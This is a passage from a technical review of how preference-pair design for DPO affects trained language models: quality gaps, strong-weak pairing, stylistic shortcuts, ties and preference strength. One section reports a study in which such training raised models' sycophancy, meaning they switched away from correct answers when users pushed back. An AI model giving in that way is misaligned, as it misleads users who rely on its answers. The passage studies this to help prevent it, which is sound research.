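The quality of the chosen responses also stopped mattering much once it reached the student's own level. The team compared the best result for each model that generated chosen responses. This comparison should have favoured larger models, which had more smaller models to pair with (six for the 72B model, one for the 1.5B), so the levelling off is quite convincing.

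Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse than it had been before DPO. Both used the 72B model's responses as the chosen ones, with rejected responses from the 32B model in one dataset and the 14B model in the other. The 72B model's responses were good examples to imitate, since supervised fine-tuning on them improved the student more than fine-tuning on any smaller model's responses. If good chosen responses were enough, these two datasets should have been among the best for DPO.

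During training on both datasets, the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely, an effect Razin and colleagues studied as likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues tentatively suggest that displacement does more damage when both responses are much better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid answers it would benefit from copying.

This fits the results of Xiao and colleagues, who found that narrow gaps wasted training but did no harm when both responses came from the model's own range. But it doesn't explain why the 32B-over-14B dataset did no damage, since those answers were also much better than the student's.

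Wrong labels may be part of the explanation. The team always labelled the larger model's answer as chosen, but the 32B model probably gave a better answer than the 72B model to many prompts. Even for the 3B and 1.5B models, GPT-4o disagreed with the size-based label on 19.5% of pairs. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that DPO did harm when labels were completely random, and labels between two nearly equal models may come close to that. Having GPT-4o relabel the 72B-over-32B pairs would help separate the two explanations, but the team relabelled only the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, which changed the average from 63.4 to 62.9.

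These two datasets are the closest either team came to the situation of a developer whose models all give good answers. They provide only two results, with one student and one family of models, but they show that excellent chosen responses can't make a dataset effective when the rejected ones are nearly as good.

### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a method that sorts points into two classes with a flat boundary. Each model corresponds to a direction in d-dimensional space. Its strength α is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the correct one, so a perfect model has a strength of 1 and one that does no better than random guessing has a strength of 0.

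A student with strength α₀ learns to prefer the answers of a teacher with strength α₁ to those of a weaker teacher with strength α₂. On average, each training step moves the student towards the first teacher and away from the second. The student improves at first if

(α₁ − α₂) · (1 − α₀²) > α₀ · s

where s measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors resembles the student's own errors. The left side depends on the difference between the teachers and not on how good either of them is, so both can be weaker than the student. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors point in nearly perpendicular directions, which makes s small. Training must also stop in time, before the teachers' errors build up.

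For example, suppose a student is 80% accurate and its two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. Their strengths are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the left side is about 0.10. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers will improve the student.

The same calculation shows why near-ties are a problem. If the weaker teacher is 69% accurate instead of 60%, the left side falls to about 0.009, and the number of dimensions that guarantees the same success rate rises about a hundredfold, to roughly 160,000. The calculation assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated. Two models from the same family probably share many errors, which would cancel out and make learning easier.

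The theorem shows that a student can learn from two teachers that are both worse than it is, though in a much simpler task than writing answers. It doesn't predict the levelling off at 0.55 or the harm from the 72B model's pairs.

### How far the two results can be reconciled

The teams' conclusions differ more than their results do. Pan and colleagues' best dataset brought Tülu-3-8B-SFT to 36.5% on AlpacaEval 2, and Geng and colleagues reached 36.1% with responses from a 3B model. The comparison is rough, because Geng and colleagues had about six times as many prompts and used a version of DPO that adjusts for length. Even Pan and colleagues' weakest UltraFeedback pairs raised the student's win rate from 12.7% to over 21%.

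The teams also covered different ranges of chosen quality. Pan and colleagues drew their six controlled datasets from UltraFeedback's original responses, which came from 17 models, 14 of them weak enough to pass Geng and colleagues' filter. Many of the chosen responses were therefore probably worse than the student's own, and Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters in that range. This can't be checked, because Pan and colleagues scored some of the student's responses with the same reward model but reported no separate average for them. The difference in range also wouldn't explain why moving from high to best chosen responses still added 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 in the first table.

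The choice of benchmark may explain that. Pan and colleagues rely mainly on AlpacaEval 2, which is one of the 11 benchmarks in Geng and colleagues' average, and its scores vary much more with the training data than those of most of the others. Across Geng and colleagues' three datasets from small models, the AlpacaEval 2 score ranged from 15.8 to 36.1, while the overall average ranged only from 59.3 to 63.4.

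Most importantly for near-tied pairs, Pan and colleagues never tested a very small gap. Their smallest average gap was 1.0, in the Open Assistant data, and the smallest in the six controlled datasets was 1.34. If the reward scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, people would pick the better response about 73% and 79% of the time at these gaps, respectively. They acknowledge that DPO has little to learn from when the chosen and rejected responses are almost the same. They claim that widening the gap brings little benefit once there is enough contrast, and Geng and colleagues found the same above 0.55.

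The two studies also labelled responses differently. Pan and colleagues ranked the responses to each prompt, so in their main experiment the chosen response never scored lower than the rejected one. Geng and colleagues labelled responses by model size, so a smaller average gap also meant more wrong labels. Some of the benefit they attribute to a wider gap may come from more accurate labels.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports results for pairs with no quality gap. Trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs whose two responses had equal scores, Llama-3-8B reached a length-adjusted win rate of 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2 when both responses were good and 2.9% when both were bad. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 4.2% and 3.3%. Good responses therefore made little difference without a gap, although the datasets were small.

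Later experiments have not settled whether the quality of the chosen response matters more than the gap between it and the rejected one. Lee, Zhou and colleagues kept the rejected responses fixed and took the chosen ones from increasingly capable models. Scores on science and programming rose steadily, but scores on mathematics, the subject of the training data, barely moved. The team attributes the gains to the wider gap, but the chosen responses also improved, which could equally be the cause.

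They also found that the direction of the preference mattered little in mathematics. Training on pairs with a correct solution chosen over an incorrect one raised the average from about 71.1% to 73.0%, but training on pairs with the incorrect solution chosen also helped somewhat. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reversing the labels made the model worse. A wrong final answer can follow mostly sound reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

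Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) report the strongest evidence against relying on the quality gap between two models in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. Three of the models got worse, while all six improved when trained on responses from many models labeled by an LLM judge. Taking the chosen responses from a 32B model, which should give both better answers and a wider gap, did not match those results. Curci and colleagues attribute this to differences in style between the two models, a side effect of pairing a strong model with a weak one.

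Some developers now set a minimum for both the quality of the chosen response and the quality gap. For the helpfulness data described in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a judge model scored several responses to each prompt from 1 to 10. The developers kept a prompt only if its best response scored above 6 and its worst scored at least 2 points lower. This rule excludes prompts whose responses all score 9 or 10.

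## Can contrast be restored by pairing strong responses with weak ones?

When every response to a prompt scores 9 or 10, a developer can discard the prompt or add a worse response for comparison. The Allen Institute for AI added worse responses for its Olmo 3 models, and benchmark scores rose. But strong and weak models also differ in formatting, length and how readily they give in to a user, and a model trained on their answers can learn those differences too.

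### Better generators without better results

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started from the preference-data recipe for its predecessor, OLMo 2. In that recipe, a pool of language models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o's scores determined which answer was chosen and which was rejected. The team updated the pool and replaced the judge with GPT-4.1, then trained a 7-billion-parameter development model with DPO. Its average score over nine benchmarks was 55.5 with the old data and 55.4 with the new.

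The team suspects that the new generators were all too good, which left little contrast within the pairs. To make the rejected responses worse, the team changed two steps. First, of the four models that answered each prompt, drawn from a pool of more than 20, exactly two had to come from a list of seven weaker models, such as Qwen3-0.6B and OLMo 2 1B. Random draws would have included at least two weak models for only about a third of the prompts. Second, the team used the lowest-scoring of the four responses as the rejected one, instead of a random lower-scoring one.

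They also built pairs without a judge, following Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The table shows the average and four of the nine benchmarks, including BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | BBH | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 51.9 | 23.8 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 |
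| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 35.2 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 84.5 |
| New generators and judge | 55.4 | 47.5 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 80.8 |
| The same, with two weak models per prompt | 56.3 | 44.4 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, no judge | 57.6 | 46.1 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 |
| Judged and judge-free pairs together | 60.4 | 49.8 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 |

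The two steps added 2.0 points, which supports the team's explanation, though some of the gain may come from more accurate labels.

The new generators changed the scores on individual benchmarks, although the overall average stayed the same. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 12.3 points, while the average of the other eight benchmarks fell by 1.7. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that improving the chosen responses helps most on AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4.1 also graded AlpacaEval 2, so the model may have learned to write responses that GPT-4.1 rates highly. But the judge-free pairs did nearly as well on that benchmark, so this is probably not the main reason for the gain.

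Combining the judged and judge-free pairs gave the best average, 2.8 points above the judge-free pairs alone. BBH accounts for 1.9 of those points, and the average lead on the other eight benchmarks is 1.0. The evidence that the two kinds of pairs complement each other therefore depends heavily on one benchmark.

The final dataset has about 260,000 pairs, including 10,000 from multi-turn conversations in which the two responses differ only in the last turn. In tests with judge-free pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles stopped improving after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition were still rising. The team therefore tuned the amount of data as a training setting.

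### Keeping the answers short

Chosen responses tended to be longer than rejected ones in both kinds of pairs. The gap was at least 538 tokens in a fifth of the judged pairs and at least 564 tokens in a fifth of the judge-free pairs. LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, and larger models tend to write them. For ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations, the team kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

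The filter made the model's answers much shorter but lowered its scores on mathematics benchmarks, where working through more steps helps. Ettinger and colleagues still preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models themselves. After the final reinforcement learning stage, the model trained on filtered pairs also had better benchmark scores. They think this is because that stage limited the 7B model's responses to about 8,000 tokens, so a concise model could fit more reasoning into each response.

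### Pairs for reasoning models

The institute also used strong-weak pairing for Olmo 3 Think, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Few openly available models did this at the time, so the team couldn't assemble a varied pool for a judge to score. They again paired Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-0.6B, this time with reasoning switched on.

Supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's responses lowered a 7B development model's average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. Using DPO instead, with those responses as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected, raised the average to 72.9. Fine-tuning hurt the 7B model even though Qwen3-32B was better on all ten benchmarks. The team suspects this happened because the 7B model had already trained on better examples of reasoning.

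The gains persisted after reinforcement learning. A model trained with DPO first averaged 74.1, and one that skipped it averaged 71.9, though the team ran each version only once. The team used 150,000 pairs for the 7B model and 200,000 for the 32B model.

In *Olmo 3*, an Interconnects post announcing the models, Lambert says the recipe closely resembles the one Hugging Face used for its small open model SmolLM3. He attributes much larger gains than the team expected to the "very consistent delta" between the two Qwen models. But if one model always writes the better answer, its stylistic habits are as consistent as its higher quality.

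### How style gives away the label

Curci and colleagues worked out how well a single habit can predict the label. Suppose the model that writes the chosen responses uses bullet points in a share p_c of its answers, and the model that writes the rejected ones uses them in a share p_r. A classifier sees only whether each response has bullet points. If exactly one does, it picks the response from the model that uses them more often, and otherwise it guesses. Its accuracy is

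1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

Suppose 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones have bullet points. In 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8), only the chosen response has them, and the classifier is right. In 4% (0.2 × 0.2), only the rejected response has them, and the classifier is wrong. In the remaining 32%, both responses or neither have them, so the classifier guesses and is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore 64% + 16% = 80%, without any information about the content of the answers.

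For comparison, GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of Geng and colleagues' pairs from a 3B and a 1.5B model. Bullet points could predict such a label about as well as a judge's assessment of quality, and they are much easier for a model to learn. Three independent habits with the same 80–20 split would together predict the label 94% of the time.

Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the difference in their habits stays the same. Averages over the whole dataset may also hide this difference. If the stronger model uses more bullet points in mathematics and fewer in programming, the two could cancel out. But the student can still distinguish mathematics questions from programming questions and learn a separate shortcut for each.

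Curci and colleagues then looked for such shortcuts in real pairs. Qwen3-32B wrote a longer response than Qwen3-0.6B in 81% of cases. For school maths problems, they trained a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected responses using 11 formatting features, such as bold text and boxed answers. The classifier ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another.

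The formula shows that a shortcut is available, but a student might ignore it or learn it without harm. To see what happens in training, Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from the preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT, a 1-billion-parameter model, and replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models. They did this for five different pairs. Training on the original judged data raised the student's average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training on single-pair data lowered it by 0.14 points on average, and the best pair, Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, raised it by only 0.67.

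Length can't be the whole explanation, because two of the five pairs had almost no difference in length and still did badly. During training, students ranked the single-pair data correctly about 27 percentage points more often than the judged data, without a matching gain on the benchmarks. Curci and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the students were exploiting style, but a wider difference in true quality would also make pairs easier to rank. The researchers didn't test whether scores recovered after removing the style differences, which they consider impractical for such a varied dataset.

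Their results conflict with Olmo 3's, where judge-free pairs beat the OLMo 2 data by 2.1 points. The generators can't explain this, because both teams tried the same two Qwen models. The student models were different, and Olmo 3's had already been trained on long reasoning examples. The results do agree on IFEval, where judge-free pairs lowered the Olmo 3 development model's score by 4.6 points. Single-pair data left OLMo2-1B-SFT's IFEval score almost unchanged, while judged data raised it by 7.8 points.

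Sun and colleagues found that pairing strong answers with weak ones can make a stronger student worse. They trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the answers of a 7B search model to those of a 3B one from the same family, ZeroSearch. The student's score on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several searches, dropped by 1.3 points.

ZeroSearch models learn to search using another language model in place of a search engine. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two ZeroSearch models trained with different substitutes and so learned different ways of searching. If so, the larger model's answers would differ from the smaller one's in more than quality. They saw a similar failure with another family of search models, but all seven pairs in their main experiments improved Qwen3-8B's average score. A developer would need to test a pair before relying on it.

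### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Benchmarks for mathematics or programming can also miss changes in how a model treats its users. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, and followed each correct answer with one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook disagrees. The sycophancy rate is the share of challenges after which the model switched to a wrong answer.

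For Olmo-3-7B, the rate was 12% before DPO, 32% after it and 33% after reinforcement learning. About half of the DPO data are judged pairs, and the other half pair responses from Qwen3-32B with responses from Qwen3-0.6B, without a judge. The rate was 21% after training on only the judged half and 38% after training on only the judge-free half.

The two Qwen models differ greatly on this test. Qwen3-32B gave in to 13.6% of challenges and Qwen3-0.6B to only 0.6%. To see whether such differences carry over, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more students on responses from other pairs of models. They compared each student's rate with the logarithm of the ratio between its teachers' rates, ln(s_C / s_R), where s_C is the rate of the model behind the chosen responses and s_R that of the model behind the rejected ones. The ratio accounted for 76% of the variation between students (R² = 0.76). Some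 of the results, in percent, for a student that started at 12.5:

| Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | Chosen teacher's rate | Rejected teacher's rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6 | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 13.6 | 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | 11.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
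| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 6.6 |

The first student became almost three times as sycophantic as its chosen teacher. Geng and colleagues saw a similar overshoot in their experiment with bold headings.

Swapping the labels on the same responses lowered the rate from 38.1% to 0.6%, so the prompts and texts alone did not cause the increase. Swapping them is a poor remedy, however, because the student learns to prefer the worse answers. Its accuracy on the full set of multiple-choice questions fell from 56% to 39%, partly because it more often failed to give a readable answer.

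The ratio of sycophancy rates is only a partial explanation. Qwen3-14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet preferring Qwen3-14B's answers doubled the student's rate, and preferring Qwen3-4B's answers halved it. Some other difference between larger and smaller Qwen models must matter. Six of the pairs include Qwen3-0.6B, whose very low rate makes the ratio extreme, so these pairs probably strongly influence the correlation.

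Blank and colleagues looked for examples that could have taught the student to give in. Only 4% of the data are multi-turn conversations. The user corrects a fact in just 11 of them, and none of those 11 shows the assistant giving up a correct answer. The researchers then had a language model check every pair for agreement with the user's opinions. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so the data, taken at face value, should discourage sycophancy.

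Filtering didn't help either. The team ranked pairs with a method that compares the change in a model's internal activations during DPO with the difference between the two responses in each pair. In earlier work by other researchers, removing the 30,000 pairs that this method ranked highest reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but here removing as many as 60,000 hardly affected sycophancy. The team also used another method to select the 25,000 judge-free pairs most likely to teach sycophancy, but training on them produced little or no more of it than training on 25,000 random ones.

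The trait seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. Students trained on random judge-free pairs had a rate of 14% with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 31% with 75,000, so a filter that leaves 200,000 pairs leaves far more than enough to pass on the trait. Changing the loss didn't solve the problem either. All six alternatives to DPO that the team tried gave rates of 32% or more, and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses gave 21%.

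The effect also appeared in a second model, Tülu 3. Its original judged data had lowered its rate from 11% to 7%. When the team kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27%.

However, the results depend on how the user objects. When the user named a specific wrong answer, Olmo-3-7B gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards. Tülu 3 gave in less often after training on the Qwen pairs (60%) than before (71%). The study shows a large increase in one form of sycophancy in student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but doesn't establish that strong-weak pairs make models more sycophantic in general.

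### More generators, a judge or both

If the trouble comes from using only two generators, a developer can use more of them. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by their benchmark scores and took the two responses in each pair from different tiers, with the higher tier's response as the chosen one. No model judged the individual pairs. The table shows the average change over seven benchmarks, in points:

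| Student | Single pairs (average of five) | Nine generators, no judge | Many generators with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Adding generators closed just over a quarter of the gap between single pairs and judged data. All of the improvement came from IFEval. On the other six benchmarks, the nine generators added about 0.1 points on average, compared with about 0.2 for the single pairs.

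Sun and colleagues also found that pooling pairs has limits. Qwen3-8B averaged 74.9 when trained on reasoning data from three pairs of models at once, below the 77.2 it reached with the best pair alone. Training a separate small set of additional weights on each pair's data and then merging the three sets raised the average to 79.3. The pairs therefore contained complementary information, but the student benefited less from it when trained on all of them together.

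With a judge, the model that wrote a response no longer determines its label, since a weak model's response can win when it is better. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing generators with similar rates of sycophancy, and suggest using a judge with a large pool as the practical way to do this. Matching the rates directly would protect only against traits the developer thought to measure. A judge adds its own biases, such as a preference for longer responses. It also adds some cost, but a developer who already generates responses with many models has to pay only for the scoring.

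For Olmo 3, the judged pairs with deliberately weakened rejected responses look like the better choice if a developer wants only one kind of pair. They gave nearly the same benchmark average as the judge-free pairs (57.4 against 57.6) and a lower sycophancy rate (21% against 38%). The judged pairs still contain a built-in difference between strong and weak generators, which may be why the sycophancy rate rose above the initial 12%. Adding the judge-free pairs raised the benchmark average by another 3.0 points, half of them from BBH, but also raised the sycophancy rate to 32%.

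## What if annotators may report a tie or a degree of preference?

Weakening the rejected response makes a pair easier to label. A developer can instead leave both responses unchanged and let annotators report a tie or a degree of preference. Some projects collect such labels and then discard many of the labeled pairs. For Llama 3, Meta trained with DPO only on pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better" than the rejected one, and dropped pairs with similar responses. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) consider this kind of filtering wasteful.

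### What a forced choice discards

Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers and split evenly. They may all be guessing because none of them has a preference, or 50 may firmly prefer one answer and 50 the other. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) regards the first case as a tie and the second as genuine disagreement. In one example of disagreement, a user asks for recipes for five blue cocktails. One response starts with the first recipe and the other with a chatty introduction, and two annotators prefer different responses.

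Forced choices from anonymous annotators look the same in both cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that these choices reveal the overall balance of preference, but not how much of a split comes from lasting disagreement and how much from people with no clear preference. A tie button would separate the two groups of 100, because only the guessers would press it. Asking everyone twice would also help, since about half of the guessers would change their answer. If everyone is indifferent, a developer can use either answer, but if people disagree, the model may need to adapt to the user.

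### A Bradley-Terry model with ties

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties decades ago. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper assumed that judges declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold α. If d is the reward of response A minus that of response B, then

P(A preferred) = σ(d − α)

P(B preferred) = σ(−d − α)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. In 1970, Roger Davidson proposed a different formula, in which ν controls how common ties are:

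P(A preferred) = e^(d/2) / ( e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν )

P(tie) = 2ν / ( e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν )

Both models reduce to Bradley-Terry when their parameter is zero. Chen and colleagues chose α = 1.1 and ν = 1, so that judges declare a tie half the time when two responses are equally good. With these values, the models give the following probabilities for the birthday messages (a gap of 0.1) and the explanations of the blue sky (a gap of 2):

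| Pair | Model | Better response wins | Tie | Worse response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | Bradley-Terry | 52.5% | – | 47.5% |
| Birthday | Rao-Kupper | 26.9% | 49.9% | 23.2% |
| Birthday | Davidson | 26.3% | 50.0% | 23.8% |
| Sky | Bradley-Terry | 88.1% | – | 11.9% |
| Sky | Rao-Kupper | 71.1% | 24.6% | 4.3% |
| Sky | Davidson | 53.4% | 39.3% | 7.2% |

In Davidson's model, allowing ties doesn't change the ratio of wins to losses, which stays at about 7.4 to 1 for the sky pair. In Rao and Kupper's model, the ratio rises to more than 16 to 1 because most judges who would have narrowly picked the worse answer now declare a tie.

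### Training on tied pairs

Chen and colleagues put each model in place of Bradley-Terry in the DPO loss. In the Rao-Kupper version, the gradient on a tied pair has the weight

σ(α − m) − σ(α + m)

where m is the implicit reward margin. The weight is zero when the margin is zero. At a margin of 2 it is −0.67, and the minus sign means that training pulls the margin back towards zero. Davidson's version does the same about a third as hard. Ordinary DPO, by contrast, would keep widening the margin.

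To test the two versions, the team sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, which compares a translation with a human reference. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the model's translations worse. When trained on the same mixture, the tie-aware versions did about as well as DPO trained on the clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference model. A test on summaries gave similar results.

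Learning from ties also changed how the models classified new pairs. With β at 0.1, the Rao-Kupper version correctly classified 71.7% of unseen tied translation pairs, compared with 33.1% for DPO trained on clear pairs, but accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87.1% to 74.5%. DPO's margins on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, against 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version, so DPO had learned strong preferences between translations of nearly equal quality. Automatic scores defined the ties, so the results don't show how well the method works with ties that people report.

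Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, leave the DPO loss unchanged. They give each tied pair a random label, or include it twice with opposite labels. In the second case the loss on the pair is

−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)

which is lowest when the margin is zero. If the two responses are equally good but one is longer, the model can reach that minimum only by giving length no weight. Near-ties with biased labels can teach a model the bias, whereas balanced labels on the same pairs can remove it.

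Their main test used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that reads about two hotels and recommends one. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right choice. In the training data, irrelevant details such as the street number and the size of the lobby correlated almost perfectly with it (0.99). The team then measured accuracy with this correlation kept, removed and reversed:

| Training data | Kept | Removed | Reversed |
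|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The results differ from those for translation partly because the models were tested differently. Chen and colleagues measured quality on the task the model had trained for, where ties mainly hindered the model. Thornley and colleagues found that ties had almost no effect under those conditions, but a large benefit once the misleading correlation disappeared. The translation mixture also contained more ties (half of all pairs), with labels that followed small differences in score.

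The true value of an answer to an open question, unlike that of a hotel, usually isn't easy to define. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post pointed out that a developer may have only a careful judgement of quality and a hasty one, and will sometimes call two answers equal when they aren't. One of the post's authors agreed that tie training can't go beyond the careful judgement, but said it would still reduce the weight a model gives to whatever distorts the hasty one. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses which ties to use when a developer can use only a few, by estimating how much each would reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant features.

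A more cautious option is to learn nothing from a tie. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with GraphDPO, a method for training on several ranked responses to one prompt. GraphDPO places tied responses on the same level and compares each response only with those on lower levels, so a tie does not push the model toward either response. Cho and colleagues use a loss that is meant to infer ties from ordinary labels.

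### Small labellers that may abstain

*When Labelers Stay Silent*, a 2026 ICML paper, lets labellers "stay silent" on pairs they can't reliably rank. The method treats silence as a tie and sorts ties into both-good and both-bad. This restores information about absolute quality that the Bradley-Terry model leaves out, so a developer can treat a both-good tie as evidence for both responses and a both-bad tie as evidence against both. The training objectives aim to move the model towards high-reward responses while limiting updates that the labels don't support. The method can also find ties in existing datasets without new labelling.

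The main finding is that labels from small language models that could declare ties produced better-aligned models than labels from large language models or human experts that had to pick a winner. As a hypothetical example of how this could happen, suppose half the pairs in a dataset are clear and half are near-ties. A small labeller gets 90% of the clear pairs and 52% of the near-ties right, and a large one gets 96% and 56%. If both must pick a winner for every pair, their labels are 71% and 76% accurate. If the small labeller abstains on the near-ties, its remaining labels are 90% accurate.

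The comparison changes both the labeller and the rules, so it doesn't show that small models are better judges. Experts who could declare ties might do better still. But *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) provides similar evidence. It studies a weak language model trained on a small labelled dataset to predict human preferences. According to the project page for the paper's method, *CW-PO*, training on only the weak model's most confident labels worked substantially better than training on a full set of human labels.

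### Degrees of preference

An annotator who does have a preference can also say how strong it is. Meta used this information for Llama 2's reward models in 2023, by subtracting a margin k inside the loss:

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − k )

A stronger preference sets a larger margin, so the reward model learns to separate the sky answers further than the birthday messages. HelpSteer2-Preference, a 2024 Nvidia dataset, came with a comparison of this margin loss and one that multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference. ODPO, a DPO variant from the same year, also uses a margin.

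Fixed margins assume that a given reward gap is equally easy to see on every prompt. On a vague request, annotators may disagree even when the gap is large. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore add a scale q for each prompt:

−log σ( (m − τk) / q )

Here k is the reported strength and τ sets how much it counts. A larger q makes the loss less sensitive. If τk is 1 and training has just begun, so that m is 0, the gradient's weight is 1.76 when q is 0.5 and 0.31 when q is 2.

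A single comparison isn't enough to determine q, because a gap of 1 with a scale of 1 gives the same probabilities as a gap of 2 with a scale of 2. Most prompts have only one pair, so the team trained a small network to predict the scale from the prompt. To get training data for the network, they first trained five auxiliary models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and compared each model's margins on the remaining fifth with the reported preference strengths. The best version of the method also divides each response's implicit reward by its length.

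The table shows how often a Skywork reward model preferred the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with each method to those of the same model trained with DPO. The prompts are 800 from HelpSteer3:

| Method | Uses strength | Adjusts for length | Learned prompt scale | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins | Yes | No | No | 54.8% |
| Margins and scale | Yes | No | Yes | 55.8% |
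| Margins and length | Yes | Yes | No | 56.6% |
| SimPO | No | Yes | No | 58.9% |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | 65.3% |

The first row is the cleanest test of strength labels, and the gain is small. With a 1-billion-parameter model, fixed margins won only 50.6% of the time. SimPO, which ignores strength, did better than fixed margins. The learned scale added about nine points when the method adjusted for length, but only one when it didn't. Khorasani and colleagues prove that without the adjustment, prompts whose responses vary more in length can receive a larger scale even if their preferences are no less certain.

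On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the full method scored 21.6%, the version without a learned scale 17.8% and DPO 16.4%. The results are promising but come from one random seed, and the five auxiliary models add to the compute needed for training. The team cautions that the learned scale may partly reflect errors in those models rather than uncertainty among annotators.

### Reading strength from response times

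Asking for a degree of preference takes extra effort, but annotation software can record how long each choice takes automatically. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. However, a quick annotator may spend five seconds on a near-tie while a slow one spends twenty on an obvious winner. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. Developers can also group comparisons by session or by how complex the text is, since long answers take longer to read.

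Within each group, the method uses only the order of the times. An annotator who makes coffee in the middle of a comparison ends up with one pair at the bottom of the ranking, however long the break lasts. A dummy comparison with a strength of zero goes below all the others. If the reward gaps of two comparisons are s₁ and s₂, and the first was faster, the probability of the observed ranking is

e^(s₁) / ( e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1 ) · e^(s₂) / ( e^(s₂) + 1 )

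For example, if the gaps are 1.7 for the faster choice and 0.5 for the slower one, the probability is 0.42. If the gaps are swapped, it is 0.17, so training favours larger gaps for faster choices. With a single comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Knowing how strongly people prefer one response to another helps a reward model rank responses that nobody has compared. If people strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, then B is probably better than C. Kaufmann and colleagues' method infers this strength from response times. In synthetic tests, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using only 61–83% as much data, and control runs with shuffled response times confirmed that the times were responsible for the gain. But they simulated those times, and for language models they measured strength by agreement between annotators, so the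 evidence for using real response times still comes from psychology and simulation.

### Having experts write the chosen response

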